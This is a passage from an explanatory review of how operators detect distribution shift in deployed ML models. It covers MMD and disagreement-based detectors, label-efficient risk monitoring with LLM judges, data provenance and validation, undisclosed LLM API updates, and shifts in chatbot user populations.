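Kore and colleagues could not tell whether their alarm had detected a change relevant to the classifier's task. Badea and colleagues designed an experiment to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. They took two published chest X-ray classifiers and altered 2,000 images in 30 ways, such as blurring them, adding noise or changing the brightness. One monitor applied MMD to the classifier's representation, the 1,024 numbers it computes from an image just before its last layer, compressed to 64. Another applied MMD to five of the classifier's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Over the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% and the logit monitor in 52%.

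The higher rate looks like an advantage for the representation monitor. To find out what it was responding to, Badea and colleagues changed the representation in a way that could not affect the predictions. The last layer of each classifier computes its outputs z from the representation h by

z = Wh + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. If an output is simply the sum of two numbers, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves it unchanged. More generally, adding any d for which Wd = 0 changes h but not z, because W(h + d) + b = Wh + b. With 1,024 numbers going in and only 18 outputs, seven of them inactive, there are 1,013 independent directions of this kind.

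To get a realistic direction, Badea and colleagues started from v, the direction in which the representations of ordinary images varied most, and removed the part that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁺ marks a generalized inverse. They added v_null to every image's representation at three strengths in both classifiers, for six interventions in total. No output changed by more than 0.0000000000001. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the logit monitor never did.

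The six alarms correctly detected that the representations had changed, but they could not have been warnings of harm, because every prediction was the same as before. The 30 ordinary alterations resembled these interventions in that, in the typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by its squared length, lay in directions that could not affect the five logits.

Each monitor detected some changes that the other missed, so the representation monitor is not simply a more sensitive version of the logit monitor. Badea and colleagues also shifted the logits directly, using the smallest change in the representation that would produce each shift. In the original two classifiers, the representation monitor detected five of six shifts and the logit monitor detected three. When they repeated the study with two classifiers of other designs, the logit monitor detected the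 four larger shifts, which made the predictions worse, and the representation monitor missed all six. On the ordinary alterations and the interventions that did not change the predictions, the results for these classifiers were much like those for the original two. That similarity matters because the original classifiers had fallen short of the AUC of 0.75 that the study's protocol required.

Badea and colleagues then tested which signals predict the size of the harm. They measured harm as the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Forecasts based on the movement of the average predicted probabilities had an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always guessed the average harm of other alterations. Neither signal from the representation beat the baseline. When they measured harm as a fall in AUC,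 the ranking reversed, and MMD on the representation gave the best forecasts. Some alterations helped by one measure, narrowing the gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates in 22 of the 60 combinations.

### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Their predictions mostly agree on familiar cases, where the training data constrain them, but can diverge on unfamiliar ones. A rise in disagreement therefore suggests that the training data no longer determine the answers.

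An earlier method of this kind, Detectron (2023), trains new models to disagree with the deployed one on recent cases while still agreeing with it on the training data. The operator therefore has to keep the training data and retrain during monitoring. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. During training, the last layer of the D3M model learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single set of outputs, so the operator can draw many alternative predictions for any case.

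Before release, the operator calibrates the monitor on held-out cases, which need no labels. The monitor draws a sample of, say, 50 cases, generates many alternative sets of predictions, and records the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the deployed model's predictions. Repeating this shows what range of maximum disagreement to expect when nothing has changed. After release, the monitor computes the same share for 50 recent cases and raises an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the calibration values. The false-alarm rate is then about 10%.

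The table shows how often three methods detected changes that made a model less accurate, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The MMD detector in the table learns its own version of φ from the data.

| Change | Detector | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | MMD | 9% | 12% | 27% |
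| Newly collected photographs of the same objects | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | MMD | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | MMD | 42% | 62% | 69% |

On the new photographs, MMD with 50 cases did no better than chance, while D3M and Detectron detected the change at least about three-quarters of the time. D3M's results varied widely between runs, especially on the heart disease records, where the standard deviation reached 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming.

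D3M was also tested on a change that did little harm. A model was trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied to records from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied to other age groups, its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods tested raised the alarm.

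In these experiments the model was already less accurate on the first changed case, so an alarm could come before the labels but not before the decline. If a hospital admits ten patients a day, a sample of 50 takes five days to collect, so an alarm could come nine days before the first affected patients reach the end of the 14-day period.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for D3M that depend on assumptions about how the environment changes, because no monitor of inputs alone can detect every harmful change. D3M also overlaps with uncertainty monitoring. It draws each alternative label at random from the model's probabilities, so cases the model is unsure about produce more disagreement. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of case, there may be very little disagreement.

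### Tracking errors with a few labels

The detectors described so far look for change and leave the operator to guess whether it is harmful. A different approach is to estimate the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, and raise an alarm only if that rises above a limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a version in 2022 that uses labeled cases only. It computes a cautious upper bound U₀ on the risk before release and a cautious lower bound Lₜ on the average risk from release up to time t. It raises an alarm when

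Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound holds at all times at once, so the operator can check every day without adding to the total probability of a false alarm. This promise is stricter than that of a CUSUM, which only limits how often false alarms occur on average, and it makes detection slower.

*Sequential harmful shift detection without labels* (Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no new labels. It uses old labeled cases to train a second model that estimates the deployed model's error on each case. It then uses other old cases to set a cutoff for these estimates, so that most cases above it have large errors. After release, the monitor tracks the share of new cases above the cutoff. The method works only if the second model's estimates remain reliable in the new environment, which the operator can't verify without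 labels. When Badea and colleagues built a simplified version, the second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, which they warn was too weak for a fair test of the method.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many unlabeled cases with a few labeled ones. A separate model, which may be a large language model acting as a judge, supplies provisional labels for all of them. The risk estimate is

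estimated risk = η × (average provisional loss on unlabeled cases) + (average true loss on labeled cases) − η × (average provisional loss on labeled cases)

Suppose η = 1 and the judge marks 12% of 1,500 unlabeled answers as wrong. On 100 labeled answers, it marks 10% as wrong, but people find that 15% are wrong. The judge underestimates the error rate on these by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabeled answers is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%.

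The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, because the labeled cases correct the judge's bias. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy, which raises the lower bound and makes the alarm fire earlier. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and the method adjusts η using past data.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model answering questions, with one labeled and fifteen unlabeled questions at each step. From step 200 they introduced harder questions that the model could not answer correctly. The average risk since the start crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method, which uses both labeled and unlabeled questions, raised an alarm at around step 500, and the version that uses only labels did so at around step 530. In a test on increasingly noisy photographs, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method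 raised an alarm at around step 760 and the labels-only version at around step 800. A monitor with no new labels never raised an alarm during that test.

Both alarms in the language-model test came after the risk had crossed the limit. The combined method reacted about 300 steps after the questions changed and 220 steps after the crossing. The latter delay was 12% shorter than with labels alone. Better judges led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 for the weakest judge tested. The gain is useful if labels are expensive, because the operator pays for fewer of them before learning of the problem.

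Some of the delay comes from averaging over the model's whole history. If the risk jumps by J at step s and stays there, the average since the start exceeds the limit at step

t = s / (1 − ε/J)

With s = 200 and t = 280, ε is about 29% of J. If the same jump came at step 2,000, the average would not cross the limit until step 2,800, because it would include many more steps from before the jump. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting declines rather than brief ones. An operator who wants a faster alarm can restart the average at intervals or use a CUSUM, in which a long period of good performance does not offset later errors.

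The method also assumes the labeled cases come from the current environment. It suits chatbots better than loan models because a person can grade a chatbot's answers the same day.

### Early compared with what?

These detectors need cases from after a change, so when an abrupt change harms a model at once, they may raise an alarm before the labels arrive but not before performance falls. If the change is gradual, a detector may detect it while the loss of accuracy is still within the operator's tolerance. In the X-ray experiment by Badea and colleagues, the representation monitor detected 90% of the mildest alterations and the logit monitor 45%. The representation monitor would probably respond first to a scanner that slowly deteriorates, but it would also respond to changes that never affect a diagnosis.

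Measuring how early a detector fires requires knowing when the change happened, which is rare for real data. Lukats and colleagues ran seven detectors that use no labels on eleven real data streams, but only one stream, with five abrupt drifts, had drift dates precise enough to measure delays. The table gives each detector's results at its best settings. The score is the average interval between false alarms divided by the average detection delay, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. The Discriminative Drift Detector, which is unrelated to D3M, trains a classifier to tell old data from new and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds.

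| Detector | Delay, observations | Observations between false alarms | Drifts missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative Drift Detector | 92 | 20,664 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 146 | 4,927 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 133 | 5,185 | 20% | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | 220 | 2,328 | 0% | 10.6 |
| OCDD | 340 | 3,348 | 20% | 7.9 |
| IBDD | 211 | 2,451 | 40% | 7.0 |
| UDetect | 248 | 1,446 | 20% | 4.7 |

The detector with by far the best score missed three of the five drifts. An operator worried about missing a dangerous change would do better with BNDM, which found all five but raised false alarms about four times as often. These figures are optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results. With other settings, some detectors never raised an alarm or raised one at fixed intervals regardless of the data.

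For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly, for example by the accuracy of a model that restarted from scratch after each alarm. This favors detectors that raise many alarms. In one stream, predicting that each case has the same class as the one before it is right about 90% of the time. Frequent restarts improve accuracy there even when nothing has changed, because they make the model rely on the latest cases.

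Even when the date of the drift is known, an alarm may be an early warning of harm or a response to a harmless change. To tell which, the operator has to decide in advance how large a drop in performance counts as harm and how soon after an alarm it must occur, then wait for the labels. The operator also has to check how often such drops follow periods without an alarm. In the sales data of Eck and colleagues, every reported test was significant throughout March 2022, but no model got worse that month. If one model's accuracy had collapsed on March 25, the same alarm would have looked like a warning more than two weeks ahead.

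## Can records of where the data comes from give early warning?

Drift detectors need cases from after a change to detect it. But many changes to a model's inputs begin with a decision, such as a hospital choosing to replace its record software, and that decision is often documented before the first affected case arrives. Monitoring provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to it before it reached the model, can give warning of changes that people make to the data supply, sometimes weeks ahead. It gives no warning of changes in the world that leave the data supply the same.

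### How the warning arises

Suppose a fraud model uses each cardholder's average spending over the past 30 days. One program converts the amounts in a card network's payment records into dollars, and another averages them. To monitor provenance, the operator stores the source of each value, the version of that source, and the version of each program that transformed the value. The operator also logs suppliers' notices and planned software releases. When a notice arrives or a version changes, software looks up which inputs depend on that source or program and which models use those inputs.

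This warning needs no labels, and an advance notice needs no new cases either. Its lead over an alarm based on the error rate is

lead = notice period + label delay + time to gather enough labels

In the earlier example of an error rate that rose overnight from 8% to 11%, the alarm came on about the fortieth day. If the cause was a new currency format that the supplier announced two weeks ahead, the operator could have known about 54 days before the alarm. If the supplier gave no notice but changed the version number along with the format, the operator could still have known about 40 days before. In practice, the warning is shorter by the time someone needs to read the notice and work out which models it affects.

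Advance notice of a change gives the operator time to find out whether the model will get worse, which a log entry alone doesn't show. If the supplier can deliver some old cases in the new format, the operator can measure any loss of accuracy before the switch, because those cases already have labels.

| What to record | A change it can reveal | When the operator can know |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers and their notices | A lender changes credit bureaus | Before the switch |
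| Sensor type, software version and settings | An update changes the contrast of X-rays | Before, if announced; otherwise from the first image |
| Codes, units and table layout (the schema) | Amounts arrive in cents instead of dollars | Before, if announced; otherwise from the first records |
| Share of missing values in each field | A broken link leaves customers' ages blank | From the first batch |
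| Age of the data | A nightly update fails, so the model uses old figures | After the first missed update |
| Rules for collecting inputs and labels | A hospital starts testing only patients with symptoms | Before the rule takes effect |
| For language models: model version, system prompt (standing instructions), retrieval sources (documents the system searches) and tools (programs it can run) | A new document collection changes the answers | Before, for the operator's own changes; for a supplier's, only if disclosed |

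Sensor settings matter even when the machines look identical to their users. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, a study of about 40,000 breast-screening examinations, reports that many versions of scanner software were in use and that the resulting differences in the images may affect an AI tool. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used images from routine quality control to count such differences across the United Kingdom. An operator could run the same check at each hospital before launch.

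### A hospital replaces its record system

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston moved its intensive care records from the CareVue system to MetaVision. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied how such a switch affects models that use a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die there. The data covered 21,877 stays from 2001 to 2012 and included the true year of each.

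CareVue and MetaVision use different codes for the same measurement. Heart rate, for example, is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. After the switch to MetaVision, a model trained on CareVue codes receives no heart rate data under item 211. The software fills the gap as it would for any missing measurement, so the model still produces a prediction and nobody gets an error message.

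Nestor and colleagues retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year. They ran this test once with the raw codes and once after experts grouped the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. The table shows the largest fall in AUC from the first test year, 2003, to any later year. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for data recorded over time.

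| Model | Largest AUC loss, raw codes | Largest AUC loss, grouped by clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, performance fell rapidly in 2008, and yearly retraining did not restore it quickly. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. A held-out test on randomly mixed years would have hidden the problem, because the random forest scored 0.82 on that kind of test but averaged 0.76 on future years.

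The date of the switch could have been known in advance, because a hospital replacing this software has to buy the new system, set up its codes, train the staff and choose a starting day. Anyone who knew that a model used CareVue codes could have predicted that its inputs would go blank on that day, and could have matched the old codes to the new ones beforehand. But Nestor and colleagues studied the switch a decade later, so the case doesn't show whether the people planning it would have told a model's operators.

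### Checking the data on arrival

If no notice comes, the operator can still check the data before the model uses them. A data validation rule is a condition that a record or batch must meet. For example, ages must lie between 0 and 120, at least 95% of payments must include a shop category, and the table must be less than a day old. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that such checks deserve as much attention as training methods, because input errors can cancel any gain in accuracy.

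Data validation rules catch missing fields, unknown codes, impossible values and stale tables, but they can miss wrong values that look plausible. If amounts start arriving in cents instead of dollars, a $40 payment becomes 4,000, which passes a rule that amounts must be positive. A rule on the average amount would catch the change in units.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe data dependencies as a hidden maintenance burden of machine learning. A common safeguard against unannounced changes to a data source is to use a frozen copy until somebody has tested the new version, although the copy gradually goes out of date.

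Someone also has to write the rules. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, from Amazon, notes that many data sources come without any checks or even a schema. Software can infer rules from existing data, but *Auto-Validate (2021)* points out that these rules must also hold for future data. For example, a limit inferred from sales between January and November may reject normal December sales.

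Validation matters most where models retrain automatically. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes models at Meta that retrain every few hours or days, often before engineers can fix a bug. Suppose a new version of an app breaks the sound. The next model learns from the faulty audio data, and it can still pass its held-out test because the test data has the same fault. When engineers repair the sound, performance drops again because the model has adapted to the broken version.

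At first, Meta alerted engineers whenever the share of non-missing values in any input fell by more than 30%. There were tens of thousands of inputs, so at nearly any time some were broken, and most of the faults did no noticeable harm. The engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned them.

Shankar and colleagues then built a system called GATE. Each day it computes six statistics for every input, such as the average and the share of non-missing values, and converts each into

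z = (today's value − average of the past 7 days) / standard deviation of the past 7 days

The method averages the sizes of these scores over groups of correlated inputs, so that one fault doesn't set off hundreds of alarms, and raises an alarm if the day looks unlike earlier normal days. Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if performance dropped when a model trained on that day's data went into use. An alarm could therefore come before the drop, in time for engineers to block the new model.

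With the threshold set to catch 90% of bad days, GATE's alarms were 2.9 times as likely to be correct as an earlier method's on one Instagram dataset and 1.3 times as likely on another. But each dataset covered only about a month, and the first contained roughly five to ten bad days, depending on the definition. The thresholds also relied on hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which setting will catch 90% of future failures.

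### Records that nobody connects to alarms

More recent evidence suggests that many firms have the records but don't use them for early warning. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners at six organizations, including banks and online retailers. Faulty data was the most common kind of failure, coming up in six of the seven sessions.

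The teams usually stored versions of their code, settings and schemas, but consulted them only after something had gone wrong. At the firm with the most advanced monitoring, one practitioner said that when a setting changes, "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with the shift in the data that follows. A team there spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a change in how source data entered the system. Another team found after a few months that one of its filters had been discarding a quarter of its data.

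This is difficult partly because different teams own different parts of the pipeline, the chain of programs that turns source data into model inputs. Teams in only two of the seven sessions had a map showing which inputs depended on which sources. More monitoring also brought more false alarms. One team reduced these by reacting only when several signals changed at the same time, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. These are practitioners' own accounts, which Leest and colleagues did not check against alert logs.

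### Telling a broken pipeline from a changed population

A music service's model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. One week, the recorded listening time falls sharply. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the join that matches users to their listening records may have failed, replacing many real values with zeros. A real drop in listening may call for retraining and a failed join for a repair, but the listening figures alone may not show which has happened.

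*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures how inaccurate performance estimates become when they assume the wrong kind of change. It uses data from a real music service to compare two existing ways of estimating performance without new labels. Reweighting assumes that the mix of users has changed. Optimal transport, as applied in the paper, assumes that the recorded values have changed but the users' outcomes have not. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departing users the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

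| What really changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join zeroed half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Counterfactual model testing handles the two causes separately. It estimates how the model would have performed on old cases, whose outcomes are known, if they had arrived under today's conditions:

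1. The operator uses pipeline records to find which steps have changed. A flag might show, for example, that the join now fails for half of the users.
2. Software damages the old labeled cases in the same way, here by setting the listening time of half of them to zero.
3. It reweights these cases to match today's users, relying only on inputs that the fault didn't affect.
4. It runs the model on the damaged cases and scores the predictions against the old labels.

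To estimate what a repair is worth, the operator repeats the test with one fault removed:

repair gain = estimated performance without the fault − estimated performance with it

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and on three that run over time (music subscriptions, taxi trips and loan defaults). They inserted six kinds of fault: missing fields, failed joins, stale tables, delayed events, changed code mappings and changed calculations. For the music service with missing data, assuming no change gave an average error in estimated accuracy of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary reweighting and 3.0 for the new method. The new method was usually the best, but for F1 on the loan data with missing values, its average error was 0.034, compared with 0.029 for assuming no change.

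They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring at the music service, with five faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the largest visible fault was that the join supplying user profiles failed for many users. Fixing it first would have been the wrong choice, because the repair would have gained little and a changed payment code mattered more.

In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The fall occurred even without the inserted faults, as the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause, but the method would miss any change in P(Y|X) that left the inputs and the pipeline unchanged, because all the labels come from the old environment. The main experiments also assumed that the operator had identified every fault correctly, and nobody has yet reported a trial on real faults in a working system.

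### When suppliers don't disclose changes

An operator who rents a language model depends on the supplier to announce changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent if it materially affects what users experience but the supplier doesn't disclose it. Such a change may involve the model itself, its system prompt, a safety filter, retrieval, tools, or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

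In one assessment, nine companies that sell access to their own models earned an average of 44% of the available points for how well they disclose changes after release, ranging from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a name that stays fixed to one version. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. A general name can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek, for example, has used "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has upgraded the model behind it several times, so an operator who logged only that name would have recorded no change. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in use was the one described in its safety documents.

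Operators can test for some undisclosed changes themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some suppliers also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages:

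S = average over tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

It then tests S by shuffling, as the MMD detector does. Changing the model even slightly tends to change all of its probabilities, so a prompt unrelated to the change can reveal it. In experiments on small open models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly requests would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $332 for a test that uses 100 algebra questions.

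Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services hourly for more than four months and found about three dozen likely changes. The test works only where the supplier returns these probabilities, as it did for 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a common gateway. It also responds to harmless changes, such as new hardware. It can detect a change only after it happens, but because it doesn't need users' requests or labels, it can still do so well before a live metric does.

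Suppliers can't announce changes they don't know about. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A supplier can also know about a change but not its effect. In 2026, Anthropic described product changes whose effects its evaluations had missed.

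### Which changes provenance can precede

Records of where data comes from can warn of a change before it begins if someone plans the change and the model's operator learns of the plan. Examples include new record software, a new supplier or a new sensor. Planned changes also include some that no input monitor can detect. If a bank widens its definition of fraud, a log of labeling rules would show the new definition before it took effect. The operator's log could similarly warn that a hospital has decided to adopt a better drug, if it covers treatment policies as well as data.

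Accidental faults, such as failed joins and stale tables, come without warning. Validation can detect them in the first affected batch, often before the model uses the data and almost always before the labels arrive. Undisclosed changes by a supplier also come without warning, but an operator who can test the supplier's service directly can detect them similarly early.

Provenance records give no warning when the world changes but the pipeline keeps working. When the lender's applicants lose their export market, their applications still come from the same source, in the same format and with the same share of missing values. When fraudsters adopt a new tactic, their payments still pass every validation rule. A change in who uses the model can also leave the pipeline unchanged, but the operator may be able to see it in user records.

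## Can a change in who uses the model give early warning?

A model is usually more accurate for some users than for others, so its overall accuracy can change when the mix of users does. An operator who knows the accuracy for each group can forecast this change before new labels arrive. The forecast becomes unreliable when a group is new or when existing users start using the model differently.

### Forecasting accuracy from the user mix

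Overall accuracy is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of use (s) times the model's accuracy for that group (a):

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …

In an invented example, an assistant answers 94% of office workers' questions correctly and 80% of students' questions. When students send 5% of the questions, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 80% = 93.3%. If their share grows to 25%, accuracy should fall to 0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 80% = 90.5%.

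If the students' share of questions grows gradually, the operator can forecast the decline in accuracy before it happens. Each extra percentage point of students lowers accuracy by 0.14 points, so accuracy falls to 92% when students send 14.3% of the questions. If 92% is the lowest accuracy the operator will accept, and the students' share grows by two points a month, accuracy will fall below that limit in the fifth month. An operator who projects the trend after one month has more than three months to improve the model for students.

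The forecast is wrong if newcomers differ from the group's earlier members. If the new students, who send 20% of all questions, get correct answers only 70% of the time, overall accuracy is 88.5% instead of 90.5%.

A group that nobody has tested makes the forecast much less certain. Suppose retirees start sending 10% of the questions, while office workers and students send the rest in the same three-to-one ratio. The tested groups contribute 0.9 × 90.5%, or about 81.5 points, to overall accuracy. The retirees contribute between 0 and 10 points. Overall accuracy could therefore be from about 81.5% to 91.5%, and more labels from the other groups can't narrow that range.

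An alarm about a new group should therefore prompt a test of that group. If people grade 50 answers given to retirees and find 35 correct, the model's accuracy for retirees is probably between 56% and 81%, which puts overall accuracy between about 87.1% and 89.5%. A changed mix of patients can cause similar problems in hospitals, as in the sepsis-alert case described later.

### Testing language models on unfamiliar users

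*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how much worse language models perform for people unlike those in their training data. It uses the first request and reply from 479,000 English conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. These come from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's users received free access in return for sharing their chats.

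They divided the conversations by time (twelve periods), by user group (based on how early people joined and how many requests they sent a day), and by place (nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo). This produced 192 settings, each pairing an old environment with a new one.

In each setting, Seegmiller and Preum gave one small language model extra training on conversations from the old environment and gave another the same amount of training on conversations from the new one. Both models answered the same 100 requests from the new environment, and GPT-4o, a larger language model, picked the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers repeated the comparison with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, training 81 models on old environments in all.

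They also measured how much the requests had shifted. MAUVE groups similar texts and compares how often each group occurs in the two environments. A score near 1 means almost no shift. The Δ-score is the chance that a random new request is at least as typical of the old environment as a random old request is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures overlap in words and short phrases. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text of the new requests, mostly stayed close to its value for random samples.

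| What differed | Settings | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 72 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize the results as a "73% average loss", meaning that the model trained on the old environment lost an average of 73% of its comparisons with its rival. This doesn't mean its accuracy fell by 73%. Even when both answers were correct, the judge could prefer the rival's because it was more detailed.

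The time result is much weaker than that average suggests. Two equally good models would each lose about 41% of comparisons if they tied as often as these did, so losing 44% is only slightly worse than even. But the disadvantage tended to grow with the gap in time. A model trained on the first four periods and tested on the eighth lost 53% of comparisons and won about 30%.

The results for user groups and places are far more lopsided, but they are hard to interpret. Seegmiller and Preum don't report how often a model loses to a rival when both have trained on separate samples from the same group, so the 87% has no baseline. The rivals may also have had an unusual advantage from training on near-copies of some test requests. Frequent users often reused a template for their requests, and although Seegmiller and Preum kept training and test requests separate, they don't say whether they kept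 the users separate too.

The size of the shift predicted the loss rate poorly across different kinds of change. Measured by MAUVE, requests differed less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. This may be partly because the two models in a time comparison trained on overlapping periods, while those in a user-group comparison had no users in common. MAUVE predicted the loss rate better among changes of the same kind. Requests from Tokyo and California were unusually similar (MAUVE 0.54), and the model trained on Tokyo's requests lost 77% of comparisons on California's, below the 88% average for places.

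The study supports testing each user group separately, at least for small models with specialized training. It gives no accuracy figures for the formula above. It also can't show how early a warning would have come, because it compared groups side by side instead of following one deployed model.

### How quickly users and uses change

ChatGPT's user population has changed fast enough to make an old test set unrepresentative. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed OpenAI's own records and found that, among active users whose first names indicated a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after the November 2022 launch, compared with 48% by June 2025. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%.

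The mix of ChatGPT users kept changing in 2026. People who mainly use a language other than English now make up more than half of active users, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

Changes in who uses the model matter for accuracy if different groups ask for different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found differences in use by age and gender. In India, the share of use for programming and technology was 3 to 20 percentage points higher among people aged 18 to 25 than among those over 35. Age is only a rough guide to what a new group will ask for, because that range is so wide.

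User records can also show no sign of a change, because existing users may start using the model differently. Chatterji and colleagues found that the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell mainly because habits changed within cohorts, or groups of people who signed up in the same period. David Deming, a coauthor, writes in the newsletter forklightning that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within cohorts. An operator who tracked only the mix of cohorts, and assumed that each kept its old habits, would have missed most of that growth.

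The remedy is to track what people ask as well as who they are. The same formula works if the groups are topics. If the model answers 95% of work questions correctly and 85% of personal ones, a rise in personal use from 53% to 73% lowers overall accuracy by two percentage points, whoever sends the questions. But tracking topics can't reveal concept drift, because the correct answers change while the questions stay the same.

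New users seem to have contributed more to a recent change in how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, as a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on vacation.

Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. With that gap, a 20-point rise in newer users' share of conversations would lower the overall success rate by one point. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, country and type of use. The full 5-point gap is more useful for a forecast, because a rise in newer users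 also changes the mix of tasks.

The resulting decline might be temporary, because newcomers may get better at using Claude or those who get poor results may leave. The data can't separate these explanations because they don't include people who had already left. The figures also depend on how Claude classifies its own work, since it determined which conversations succeeded.

Normal weekly and seasonal patterns can look like a change in the user population. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rises from around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That swing is about twice the size of the three-month change from 35% to 42%. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An operator can avoid many false alarms by comparing each Sunday with earlier Sundays and each April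 with the previous April, but a new service won't have the data for the yearly comparison.

These company reports show that the mix of users changes quickly, but they don't test whether a forecast based on that mix would have predicted a later fall in accuracy.

### Tracking groups without reading messages

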